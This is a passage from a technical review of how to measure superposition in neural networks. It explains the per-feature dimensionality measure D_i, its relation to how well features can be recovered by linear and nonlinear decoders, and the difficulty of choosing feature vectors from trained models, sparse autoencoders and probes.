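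This helps explain why the experiments with correlated pairs gave a different result. Elhage and colleagues correlated whether the features in a set were active, but not how strongly, so each feature still carried information that couldn't be recovered from its partner. Prieto and colleagues note that all the principal components (the main directions of variation) matter in that data, which means correlated features can do little to help reconstruct one another.

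In models trained on 10,000 common words from Wikipedia, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the hidden layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but they became clear again when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing vector lengths. To restore features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs a squared length of about 1 for each feature, or about 10,000 for all the words. The linear solution for 200 dimensions has a total squared length of only 200. Weight decay therefore favours arrangements in which related words support each other's readings.

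Different groups of words in the same model can share dimensions in different ways. As the number of dimensions grew, the vectors for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues link this difference to how frequent the words are and how they are correlated, but they don't yet have a complete mathematical account of when a network will use overlap and when it will filter the overlap out.

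## Deciding whether a feature with a given share can be read back

We calculate a feature's share from the weights alone, but how well a decoder can read the feature back also depends on the data and on the decoder. Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share D_i equals the squared correlation between feature i and its tied readout, W_i · h, so in that case it measures exactly how well this readout recovers the feature.

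### Deriving the squared correlation

The tied readout of feature i is

r_i = W_i · h = Σ_j (W_i · W_j) x_j

Suppose every feature has variance σ². Because the features are uncorrelated, only the j = i term of the readout varies together with x_i, and the variances of the terms simply add up:

Cov(x_i, r_i) = σ² ||W_i||²

Var(r_i) = σ² Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. The σ's cancel, which leaves

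||W_i||⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)² = D_i

Scherlis and colleagues also assume that the features have mean zero, but the result holds without this assumption because correlations don't depend on means. It therefore holds in the toy model whenever all features are equally sparse, as long as the reading is taken before the bias and the ReLU.

We can measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. Perfect recovery gives 1, always guessing the feature's average gives 0, and larger errors give negative values. The squared correlation between the reading and the feature is the R² we get after multiplying the reading by the best constant and adding the best offset. A pentagon feature has a share of 0.4, so the best rescaled reading explains 40% of its variance.

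The rescaling matters because, for vectors of length 1, a reading that we shift to the right average but don't rescale has an R² of 2 − 1/D_i. That is 0 for an antipodal pair and −0.5 for a pentagon.

If the features' variances differ, we can multiply each feature vector by its feature's standard deviation and then apply the usual formula. For example, an antipodal pair might have two features that are each 0 or 1, with one active on 5% of inputs and the other on 0.5%, so their variances are about 0.0475 and 0.0050. Without the scaling, both shares are one half, but the squared correlation is about 0.91 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one.

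### Opposite and identical vectors

Suppose each feature in the antipodal pair is active with probability p, independently of the other. The hidden value is h = x_1 − x_2. A linear readout of either feature from h has an R² of at most 1/2, however sparse the features are.

As in the earlier two-feature example, a ReLU decoder errs only when both features are active, with probability p². Each feature's variance is p(1 − p), so, as Shi and colleagues calculate,

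R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95. (Above p = 1/3 the linear readout is better.)

If the two vectors are identical, each feature still has a share of one half, because the formula ignores the sign of an overlap. The hidden value is now h = x_1 + x_2. When h is 1, exactly one feature is active, and no decoder can identify which one. The best estimate of each feature is h/2, which is linear and has an R² of 1/2.

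At p = 0.05, opposite vectors lose information on the 0.25% of inputs where both features are active, while identical vectors lose it on the 9.5% where exactly one is active.

This comparison depends on the features never being negative. If they are equally likely to be positive or negative, opposite vectors are no easier to decode than identical ones, since reversing the sign of one feature turns one arrangement into the other.

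### Features that are active together

The comparison also depends on whether the features are active independently. In the table below, each feature still is active on 5% of inputs and has a share of one half, and only the rate at which both are active changes.

| Inputs with both features active | R² for opposite vectors, ReLU decoder | R² for identical vectors, best decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
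| 0.25% (independent) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2.5% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 5% (always together) | −0.05 | 1.00 |

When two features always appear together, opposite vectors cancel on every input, so the network stores nothing about either feature. Identical vectors lose no information, because a decoder can recover each feature by dividing by two.

Prieto and colleagues found a milder version of this in their network trained on Wikipedia words. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to 0 when it received each word on its own. On 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better in context than alone. Much of the information used to reconstruct these words came from the other words in the sample, and the weights alone can't be used to calculate how often those other words are present.

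### Untied linear readouts

A network can read a feature along a different direction from the one it writes to. For two unit vectors 60° apart, such as W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.5, 0.87), each feature has a share of 0.8. The tied readout of the first feature is x_1 + 0.5x_2, so it picks up some of the second. If we read along (1, −0.58) instead, the dot product is 1 with W_1 and 0 with W_2, so the readout returns x_1 exactly. The direction (0, 1.15) does the same for x_2.

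A share below 1 therefore doesn't imply that information is missing. It doesn't imply superposition either, at least by Elhage and colleagues' test, which is that W^T W has no inverse. Here W^T W has a determinant of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so it has an inverse. By Prieto and colleagues' definition, however, the pair is in superposition, because the vectors overlap and a decoder can recover both features. Anyone who reports whether such a pair is in superposition needs to say which definition they are using.

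For uncorrelated features with equal variance σ², the best linear readout of a feature has a squared correlation (R²) with it equal to the feature's leverage score. Scherlis and colleagues, who use this score as their alternative capacity, suspected the two were equal but wrote that they hadn't checked the math. After we subtract the averages, the best linear estimate of the feature list x is Px, where P = W^T F⁺ W is a projection. The error in feature i is entry i of (I − P)x, which has variance σ²(1 − P_ii), so R² is P_ii = W_i^T F⁺ W_i, the leverage score.

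D_i is never larger than the leverage score, so if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there is no noise, some linear readout recovers feature i with an R² of at least D_i. A high share guarantees good recovery under these conditions, but a low share doesn't rule it out.

The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, so the R² values of the best linear readouts add up to at most m. If we require an R² of 0.9 for every feature, a linear decoder can read at most m/0.9 uncorrelated features, which is about 11% more than the number of dimensions. Reading many more features than that requires a nonlinear decoder or correlated features.

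Untying the readout doesn't always improve the squared correlation. Shi and colleagues show that for unit vectors in a tight frame, the tied readout has n/m times the squared error of the best linear readout. For a pentagon, the total errors are 7.5 and 3 times the variance of one feature, respectively. The best readout vectors for a tight frame are the feature vectors scaled by m/n, so the reduction in error comes entirely from rescaling, which doesn't change the squared correlation.

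Noise limits how accurately an untied readout can recover a feature. If two features have unit vectors at angle θ, a readout vector for one that exactly cancels the other needs a length of 1/sin θ, which is 1.15 at 60° but about 57 at 1°. At 1°, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each hidden dimension would cause errors of about 0.57 in the reading. The leverage score is 1 at both angles, while D_i falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so D_i gives some indication of the problem.

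### Nonlinear decoders

The next table compares five arrangements of unit vectors. Each feature is independently 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The tied ReLU readout is the toy model's decoder without a bias.

| Vectors | Share | R², best linear | R², tied ReLU | R², best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair at 60° | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Triangle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
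| Antipodal pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Identical pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The tied ReLU readout recovers the pair at 60° less well than the triangle or the antipodal pair, even though the pair at 60° has the largest share per feature of the three. Its two vectors have a positive overlap, so the ReLU doesn't remove the interference. We can fix this without changing any shares by multiplying both vectors by √2 and adding a bias of −1 to each reading. A single active feature then gives a reading of 1 for itself and 0 for the other feature. The decoder fails only when both features are active, and R² rises to 0.95.

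Even the best possible decoder can't recover every input from the triangle. As Shi and colleagues point out, the three vectors add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active gives the same hidden vector as an empty input. Such inputs are rare in sparse data. If all three features were often active together, recovery would be poor even though each feature's share would still be two thirds.

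A feature with a tiny share can still be read back if we allow any decoder. Suppose two features lie on one line with lengths 1 and 2, so that h = x_1 + 2x_2. Their shares are 0.2 and 0.8. If each feature is 0 or 1, h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to one combination, so a decoder can recover both features perfectly. With ten features whose lengths double each time, perfect recovery is still possible, even though the feature with the shortest vector has a share of about 0.000003. But the decoder has to distinguish 1,024 values of h, so small amounts of noise would destroy the features with the shortest vectors first.

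Sparse-coding methods are more powerful than a simple ReLU but less powerful than an unlimited decoder. They search separately for each input for a small set of active features that explains the hidden vector. Shi and colleagues compare the number of dimensions needed to recover every combination of up to k active features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows roughly as k² for a single linear map and roughly in proportion to k for sparse coding with suitable feature vectors.

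Whether a feature can be read back also depends on the test data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela and Joshi (2026) tested decoders on new combinations of familiar features. Sparse coding can recover the features in this setting, but linear probes (linear readouts trained to detect a chosen property) and sparse autoencoders failed. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions and a fixed encoder that estimates how active each one is. When they kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a separate search for each input, the gap remained, mainly because many of the directions were wrong, which a better decoder can't correct.

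### Counting recoverable features

Shi and colleagues propose a measure, the packing degree, that counts only features that can be recovered. They fix a tolerance ε and a class of decoders, and look for the largest set of overlapping features that one decoder from the class can recover, each with an R² of at least 1 − ε. The packing degree is the size of this set divided by m.

With p = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the antipodal pair has a packing degree of 2 with nonlinear decoders, because both features can be recovered from one dimension, and 0 with only linear decoders. The triangle has a packing degree of 1.5 with nonlinear decoders, and the identical pair has 0 with any decoder. So with nonlinear decoders, the packing degree distinguishes opposite vectors from identical ones, which the shares do not.

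An orthogonal pair also has a packing degree of 0 because neither feature overlaps the other, even though both are perfectly readable. The packing degree can depend heavily on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5, the identical pair passes with an R² of exactly 1/2, and its packing degree rises from 0 to 2, even though no decoder can tell which of the two features was active.

The same caution applies to counts from trained networks. Using a threshold of 0.5 in a network with 800 hidden dimensions and 10,000 words, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in superposition that a linear decoder could recover and another 4,073 that needed a nonlinear one. That is about 0.65 recoverable words per dimension with a linear decoder and 5.7 with a nonlinear one. A stricter threshold would lower both figures.

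Shi and colleagues, who call D_i feature capacity, say that it describes the geometry of the feature vectors. They note that it doesn't specify a decoder or how accurately one would reconstruct the feature, doesn't measure Shannon information, and doesn't establish that the network uses the feature. Recovering the feature doesn't establish this either, because a trained decoder may find a feature that the network's later layers ignore. To show that the network uses the feature, we have to change it and measure what happens to the output.

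### Why D_i is still worth calculating

Despite these limits, D_i is still a reasonable measure of what it does describe, and we can calculate it from the feature vectors alone. The packing degree requires data, a trained decoder and a tolerance, and it is hard to compute exactly because it involves a search over sets of features and decoders.

D_i also gives a separate value for each feature. These shares can show that one feature has kept its own dimension while others have lost theirs, whereas a packing degree of 1.5 doesn't identify which features are crowded. The shares can't add up to more than the rank of W, so we can compare their total with a known limit. The sum of R² values from a nonlinear decoder has no such limit, since nearly every feature could score close to 1.

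I would therefore test whether a feature can be recovered if its share is low. I would take a high share as good evidence that the feature can be recovered linearly, provided the features are roughly uncorrelated, have similar variances and have vectors that are large relative to the noise.

### What to report beside the share

The length of the feature vector comes first, because it determines how well the feature survives noise. If each hidden dimension has independent noise with variance s², the squared correlation ρ² between feature i and its tied readout satisfies

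1/ρ² = 1/D_i + s² / (σ² ||W_i||²)

If a feature has a share of 1 but its vector has length 0.1, and the noise is a tenth as large as the feature's standard deviation, ρ² is only 0.5. If the vector had length 1, ρ² would be 0.99.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the total squared overlap, Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)², beside each feature's length. They note that a value of 1 or more means some group of other features can activate W_i as strongly as feature i can. The total is 1 for a pair of unit vectors whether they are opposite or identical, so it is better to total the positive and negative overlaps separately. An opposite pair then has a positive total of 0 and a negative total of 1, an identical pair has the reverse, and a unit-length pentagon has about 0.19 and 1.31. For features that are never negative, the positive total shows how much single-feature interference a ReLU would let through.

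Activation rates show how often the overlaps matter. Reports should give each feature's activation rate and variance, and how often it is active at the same time as the features it overlaps most. They don't need to list every pair, since 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs.

Finally, recovery should be tested directly with a named decoder. An R² of 0.95 means little unless we know whether the readout was tied, whether it had a bias or a nonlinearity, and which data it was tested on. Correlated features are worth testing both individually and in ordinary data, as Prieto and colleagues did with "Beatles". The score should also include inputs where the feature is absent. When two features have identical vectors and p = 0.05, the tied reading is exactly right on 95% of the inputs where the first feature is active, but half of all readings of 1 come from the other feature.

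## Choosing the feature vectors in a trained network

To calculate D_i, we need a vector of the right length for every feature the layer represents. A trained network's weights connect neurons to other neurons, and nothing in them marks which directions are features and which are mixtures, so we must first decide which vectors to put into the formula.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the network's feature vectors: the network's inputs, the vectors attached to its output tokens, directions found with labelled examples, and directions learned by sparse autoencoders. D_i then describes how the chosen vectors share the layer's dimensions. It describes the network's features only if the chosen vectors match them.

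The four studies in this section cover these substitutes. Only *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025), which deals with input features, calculates D_i itself. The other three use average overlaps or counts for a whole layer.

### Writing and reading vectors

Unlike the toy model, most trained networks use separate weights to write and read features, so each feature has two vectors. When the feature is active, the network adds its writing vector W_i to the hidden vector. A later part of the network reads the feature by projecting the hidden vector onto its reading vector R_i.

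We can calculate shares from either list, and the results can be very different. Suppose two writing vectors are 60° apart and have lengths 1 and 0.5, such as W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.25, 0.43). The reading vectors that recover both features exactly are then R_1 = (1, −0.58) and R_2 = (0, 2.31).

| Vectors in the formula | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing vectors | 0.94 | 0.50 |
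| Reading vectors | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Either list, scaled to length 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The shares swap because the network writes the second feature weakly, so its reading vector must be long to restore the feature to full size. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 hides the difference between the two features.

For uncorrelated features with equal variance, the best linear reading vector is F⁺W_i. If the writing vectors form a tight frame, this is W_i divided by λ, so the reading and writing vectors give the same shares. The choice between them matters when the writing vectors cover the layer unevenly.

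The writing vectors are the right choice if the question is how much of the layer each feature occupies. Reading vectors on their own show how similar the network's detectors are to one another. To find out how much interference a detector picks up, we need both lists:

(R_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (R_i · W_j)²

This ratio equals D_i when R_i points along W_i. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, it is the squared correlation between feature i and its reading, by the same derivation as for the tied readout. In the example it is 1 for both features. Applying an invertible linear map to the hidden space and undoing it in the reading weights can change D_i but not this ratio. But we have to identify two vectors for each feature instead of one.

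### Input coordinates as features

The simplest choice is to treat each input coordinate as a feature. Column i of the first weight matrix is then the writing vector of input i, with its true length, so we don't have to estimate anything. This assumes that the network's features are single inputs, not combinations of them.

Göring and colleagues used this approach to study whether networks learn useful features. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each on inputs of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1. The target was a sum of eight terms, such as z_7, z_2 z_7 and z_0 z_4, that together used eight of the 30 numbers. They compared networks trained on the true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, where there is no rule to learn.

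With 20,000 training examples, the test loss was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. With 100 examples, neither network generalised well, with losses of 6.3 and 9.5. If D_i measured the quality of the learned features, its distribution should differ clearly between the two networks trained on 20,000 examples.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the trained network showed the expected pattern, with most shares near zero and a few larger ones for the important features. According to the main text, the network trained on true labels showed this pattern in its first layer, but the pattern faded in deeper layers and was absent for shuffled labels. According to the histogram caption, however, the shares were mostly near zero for shuffled labels and spread out for true labels. The caption's conclusion is about the final layer, which may explain part of the disagreement.

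Göring and colleagues conclude that D_i is useful for measuring superposition but isn't a conclusive measure of feature quality. One reason is that the relevant inputs are generally unknown. In this experiment, someone who finds eight large shares can check whether they belong to the eight inputs in the target. On most real tasks there is no such answer to check against. Another reason is that the distribution depends on training settings. When they divided the network's output by 0.0001 during training, the shares moved closer to zero. (They also applied the same formula to training examples, and that version didn't distinguish true from shuffled labels.)

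The paper's definition doesn't specify whether W_i is a row or a column of the weight matrix, which matters a lot in the first layer. The columns are 30 vectors in 2,000 dimensions, so columns with random directions and equal lengths would each get a share of about 0.99. The rows are 2,000 vectors in 30 dimensions, so their shares can't average more than 0.015. Most rows must therefore have shares near zero whatever the network has learned, so finding that most shares are near zero would be informative only for the columns.

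Even with columns, a low share is an insensitive test for unused inputs in such a wide layer. Suppose the eight relevant inputs have vectors of length 1 in random directions. An unused input whose vector is a tenth as long still gets a share of about 0.71, because random vectors barely overlap in 2,000 dimensions. Its share falls to about 0.02 only when its vector is a hundredth as long. The lengths alone would already separate the used inputs from the unused ones at a tenth.

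In deeper layers, column i is the writing vector of neuron i in the previous layer, so D_i treats each neuron as one feature. If that neuron responds to several features, D_i measures the fraction of a dimension that their mixture gets, rather than the fraction each feature gets. The target also contains products such as z_2 z_7, which may well be features of the trained network but have no column in the first weight matrix.

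### Tokens as features

In a language model, the rows of the last weight matrix can serve as a ready-made list of feature vectors. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. The last weight matrix, called the language model head, has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden vector. Each row is therefore a reading vector. Any classifier whose last layer has one row per class also provides such a list.

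*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* analyses these rows in four families of open models, OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. It treats each token as a feature, so n is the vocabulary size and m is the width of the model. It scales every row to length 1 and takes the cosine between every pair of rows. The average squared cosine fell roughly as 1/m, although the points were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

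They also looked at the lengths of the rows before scaling them. No token had a row of length zero, and the models' vocabularies were far larger than their widths, so they concluded that language models are in strong superposition. The average length didn't depend much on the size of the model.

None of this is a calculation of D_i, but we can work out roughly what it implies. For n vectors of length 1 with an average squared cosine of c, the average of 1/D_i is 1 + (n − 1)c, so the average share is at least

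1 / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With n = 50,000 tokens, m = 1,000 dimensions and c = 1/m, the average share is at least 0.0196. It can't exceed m/n, which is 0.02, so the shares would add up to at least 98% of their limit.

With so many vectors per dimension, random directions would come just as close, so this would not be evidence that training had arranged the vectors well. The spread of the overlaps is more informative. In the study's toy models whose features had similar frequencies, the squared overlaps between the longer vectors varied much less than for random directions, though their average was about the same.

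The estimate also ignores the lengths of the rows, which D_i would normally take into account. Because it gives one average for the whole vocabulary, it can't show whether a common word has a larger share of a dimension than a rare one.

Another difficulty is that these rows can have different shares and still produce the same predictions. Softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so each has a share of one half. Adding (0, 1) to both gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles, so each share becomes 1. Subtracting the average row from every row before calculating D_i removes this ambiguity, and any report of token shares should state whether the average was subtracted.

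Tokens are also a limited stand-in for what a language model represents, since a concept such as sarcasm has no row of its own. The study calls the match between tokens and features naive and suggests that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language.

### Probe directions and class averages

If we have labelled examples of a concept, we can look for its direction in any layer. We can train a linear probe to detect the concept and use the probe's weights as the direction, or average the hidden vectors of the examples that have the concept. Both methods require us to know which concepts to look for, so they find only features that someone thought to label.

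The two methods estimate different things. A probe is a readout, so its weights form a reading vector. Averages are closer to writing vectors. If h is a weighted sum of the feature vectors and the features are independent, then

average of h when i is active − average of h when i is inactive = (average of x_i when active) × W_i

The other features contribute equally to both averages, so they cancel. The difference is the writing vector multiplied by the feature's typical strength.

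The cancellation fails when features tend to occur together. Suppose two features have orthogonal vectors of length 1, each is active on 5% of inputs, and both are active on 2.5%. The difference in averages is about (1, 0.47) for the first feature, because the second is often present too, and (0.47, 1) for the second. These estimates give each feature a share of 0.63, although the true share is 1. A linear probe would find the correct directions here.

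The length of a probe's weight vector depends on the penalty for large weights during training, and a feature the network represents weakly needs larger weights, so the length doesn't measure how strongly the network represents a feature. Scaling every weight vector to length 1 avoids this problem, but then a feature the network hardly represents counts as much as any other.

In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) applied both methods to networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Each layer updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, and a pooling step then combines all the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. They trained three common types, GCN, GIN and GAT, which differ in how they combine information from the neighbours.

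The researchers first removed features the network hadn't learned reliably. They kept a probe only if it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They kept a class only if the network recognised at least half of its examples and didn't confuse it with another class too often.

Instead of D_i, Pertl and colleagues calculated two numbers for the whole set of k remaining vectors. The first is the superposition index, the number of features per effective axis:

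SI = k / exp(−Σ_a p_a log p_a)

Here p_a is the a-th singular value of the matrix of feature vectors, divided by the sum of all the singular values. (The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the frame operator F.) The exponential gives the number of axes that the vectors effectively use, and it equals r if the vectors cover r axes equally.

For a tight frame of vectors with equal lengths, SI is exactly 1/D_i. For example, a pentagon has an SI of 5/2, and each of its features has a D_i of 2/5. SI and 1/D_i differ when the vectors cover the space unevenly. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° have an SI of 1.04, while 1/D_i is 1.25, so SI is less sensitive to this kind of overlap.

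The second number, the Welch-normalised overlap, compares the average squared cosine c between different vectors with two reference values:

WNO = (c − c_min) / (1/r − c_min)

Here r is the effective number of axes, rounded up. The average for random directions is 1/r, and c_min is the lowest average possible for k vectors in r dimensions. WNO is 0 for the best possible packing, 1 for random directions and above 1 for anything worse than random. We used the same two reference points for the sum of the D_i, and they let us correct WNO for the average expected by chance.

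Pertl and colleagues subtract the mean of all the class averages before calculating SI, to remove a component common to every class. This centring changes the geometry. If 16 classes have orthogonal vectors of equal length, centring turns them into a simplex in 15 dimensions, so SI is 1.07 and each class's share of a dimension falls from 1 to 15/16. With only two classes, centring turns an orthogonal pair into an antipodal pair and halves both shares.

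### The same network with different feature lists

In their first experiment, Pertl and colleagues trained networks on graphs that were chains of 20 nodes. Most nodes belonged to one of 16 categories, and the task was to identify every category that appeared on two neighbouring nodes. They varied the width of the last hidden layer and trained each type of network with 16 random seeds.

As the layer got wider, SI and WNO fell, rose near a width of 16, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues attribute the rise to the network learning more features at that width, which temporarily outweighs the benefit of the extra room. This complicates any measure based on a list of learned features, because the list changes from one network to the next.

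In wide layers, Pertl and colleagues got different results depending on which vectors they used. The class averages, taken after pooling, came close to the best possible packing, with SI near 1 and WNO near 0. The probe directions, taken from the node vectors before pooling, often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more. They conclude that the final stages of the network separate features that are still mixed in the node vectors.

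That is plausible, but the class averages and the probes also come from different layers, represent different concepts (a matching pair somewhere in the graph versus the category of a node or its neighbour), and estimate different kinds of vector (writing versus reading). Calculating both kinds of vector for the same concepts in the same layer would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

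The second experiment used probes before and after pooling. Its graphs contained rings of three, four, five or six nodes. One label was positive if the graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other was positive if it contained both a square and a pentagon. The network had 16 dimensions for these four shapes, so their vectors could all have been orthogonal.

The networks often didn't use that room. Pertl and colleagues trained each type with 250 seeds and counted how often at least one pair of probe directions had a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9:

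| Network, with mean pooling | Before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 1.1% |

If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine this large, both features have a share below about 0.55, whatever the other vectors are. Some of these networks still classified every test graph correctly. A small share calculated from probe directions therefore does not indicate that the layer is short of dimensions or that the network will make errors.

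Before pooling, the directions for triangles and squares also tended to align, as did those for pentagons and hexagons. Pertl and colleagues point out that a network of this kind detects rings from short walks around the graph, and detectors for rings of similar size use many of the same walks. D_i would count this overlap as crowding, although it partly reflects a real similarity between the concepts.

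### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a list without labelled examples. We train it on the hidden vectors of one layer to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few learned directions:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + …

Each z_i is the activation of a latent, and d_i is its direction. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total activation, so most latents are zero on any one input. The reconstruction has the same form as the weighted sum in the toy model, with d_i as a candidate writing vector. Row i of W_enc is the corresponding reading vector, although the ReLU and the bias also affect the reading.

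The length of each d_i is arbitrary, because doubling d_i and halving the encoder row and bias that produce z_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged. It is therefore sensible to multiply each d_i by the standard deviation of its latent's activation before calculating D_i. If the latents are uncorrelated, D_i is then the fraction of the variance along the latent's direction that comes from that latent. Latents that never activate get a vector of length zero and drop out. With this scaling, D_i depends on how often each latent is active as well as on the geometry, so it isn't directly comparable with values calculated from weights alone.

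Another problem is that the researcher chooses the number of latents. One set of SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents for a layer with 512 dimensions. As with the tokens, random directions of equal length would bring the sum of the shares to more than 98% of its limit, so only the differences between latents could be informative. Even those differences depend on whether the latents match the network's features, since an SAE can miss features or split one feature into several.

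Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAE latents but don't calculate a share for each one. They estimate how many features the layer effectively uses. First they add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a fraction p_i. The effective number of features is then

F_eff = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

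If four latents are equally active, F_eff is 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, F_eff is about 2.6. They measure superposition by dividing F_eff by the number of neurons in the layer. They say that if the result is above 1, the layer must be compressing features with some loss.

They count features this way partly because measures based on weights require the true feature vectors, which are known only in toy models. Weights also don't show how much the network uses a direction, since an SAE can contain latents that never activate. They considered using the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix, but one can't use these to identify more features than the layer has neurons. The sum of the D_i has the same limitation because it never exceeds the rank, so finding how many features share the dimensions requires some kind of count.

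Another of their objections doesn't apply to D_i, which they didn't test. They note that the weight-based measure they did test changes when we multiply all the weights by a constant, but D_i stays the same. Their measure was the total squared length of the feature vectors divided by the number of dimensions, which is the inverse of the average that Elhage and colleagues plotted.

The main weakness of F_eff as a measure of superposition is that it ignores the directions of the latents. If two latents are equally active in a layer with two neurons, the ratio is 1 whatever their directions. But each latent's share would be 1 if the directions were orthogonal, and one half if they were opposite or identical.

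A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out overlap either. Bereska and colleagues give the example of 1,000 interpretable features that count as only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. In a layer with 100 neurons, the ratio would be 0.5, which means no superposition by their definition. But by the usual definition, the layer is in superposition because it has 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. The two definitions differ most for rare features.

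### Checks on the effective count

Bereska and colleagues tested their count on 100 toy models with 20 features, five dimensions and a wide range of sparsities. They calculated reference values from the true weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's hidden vectors, as if the features were unknown. The counts from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. When they applied the squared-length measure to the SAE weights instead, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, where they expected values between 1 and 4.

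This is good evidence that the count can rank toy models by how many features they represent, but not that SAE latents would give correct values of D_i. A count can be right even if the SAE gets many directions slightly wrong, but those errors change the overlaps on which D_i depends. A high correlation also doesn't show that the counts are correct in absolute terms. Bereska and colleagues recommend using them mainly to compare networks analysed with the same SAE settings.

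They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using 20,000 text samples and the SAEs with 32,768 latents. The number of effective features was highest in an early layer, fell in the middle layers, then rose again before finally dropping. In the component with the highest count, about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The main text gives its count as 5,600 effective features, while a figure caption gives 10,000, about 20 times the number of neurons.

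Dividing the 512 dimensions by these two counts gives about 0.09 or 0.05 of a dimension per effective feature. Both figures are averages, like the one for the token vectors, and give no information about individual latents.

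## Checking how errors in the feature list change the result

A list of feature vectors from a trained network can leave features out, include one feature several times, give vectors the wrong lengths, or treat one two-dimensional feature as several one-dimensional ones. We can use small cases where we know the true features to work out how each error changes the shares.

### Missing features

Leaving a feature out of the list removes its term from the denominator of every other feature's share. The terms are squares, so the other shares can only rise or stay the same:

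1/D_i (true) = 1/D_i (listed) + Σ_{missing j} cos²θ_ij × (||W_j|| / ||W_i||)²

In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature's true share is 0.4 of a dimension. The table shows the share we would calculate if we found only some of the features.

| Features found | Calculated shares |
|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Three in a row | 0.57, 0.84 and 0.57 |
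| Four | 0.42, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.42 |
| All five | 0.40 each |

If the list contains only two neighbouring features, each appears to have almost a whole dimension, because the vectors that overlap most with them are on the far side of the pentagon and have been left out. The totals all stay within the limit of 2, so adding up the shares doesn't reveal the error.

If the listed vectors are accurate, a feature's calculated share is an upper bound on its true share. Finding more features could lower the calculated share but not raise it, so a low share would stay low.

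SAEs can miss most of the features even in simple artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some features far more frequent than others. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. The best type found 43% of the features. The other three found only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

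The true share of each feature in this data is about 0.03. A list with only 8% of the features would give about 0.28, roughly nine times the true value. But an SAE also has latents that match no feature. If these 2,944 latents point in random directions, the calculated shares fall back to about 0.03. This matches the true value only because of the number of latents, and the result would be the same if every direction were wrong.

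Leaving rare features off the list changes the result less when the features' lengths are taken from activations. In this data, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so using only those features would overestimate their shares by less than a factor of two.

### Split and absorbed features

Splitting a feature into several latents lowers its measured dimensionality. If a feature has a dimension to itself but the list contains it as k latents with the same direction and length, each latent gets a share of 1/k. With ten latents, the feature appears to have a tenth of a dimension.

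The duplicates also lower the shares of other features. Two unit vectors at 60° have a share of 0.8 each. If we list the second vector three times, the first vector's share drops to 0.57 and each copy gets 0.31. Taking lengths from activations corrects part of this error. If the three duplicate latents are rarely active and never active together, their squared lengths add up to about that of the original feature. The first vector's share then returns to 0.8, and the three copies get about 0.27 each, or 0.8 in total.

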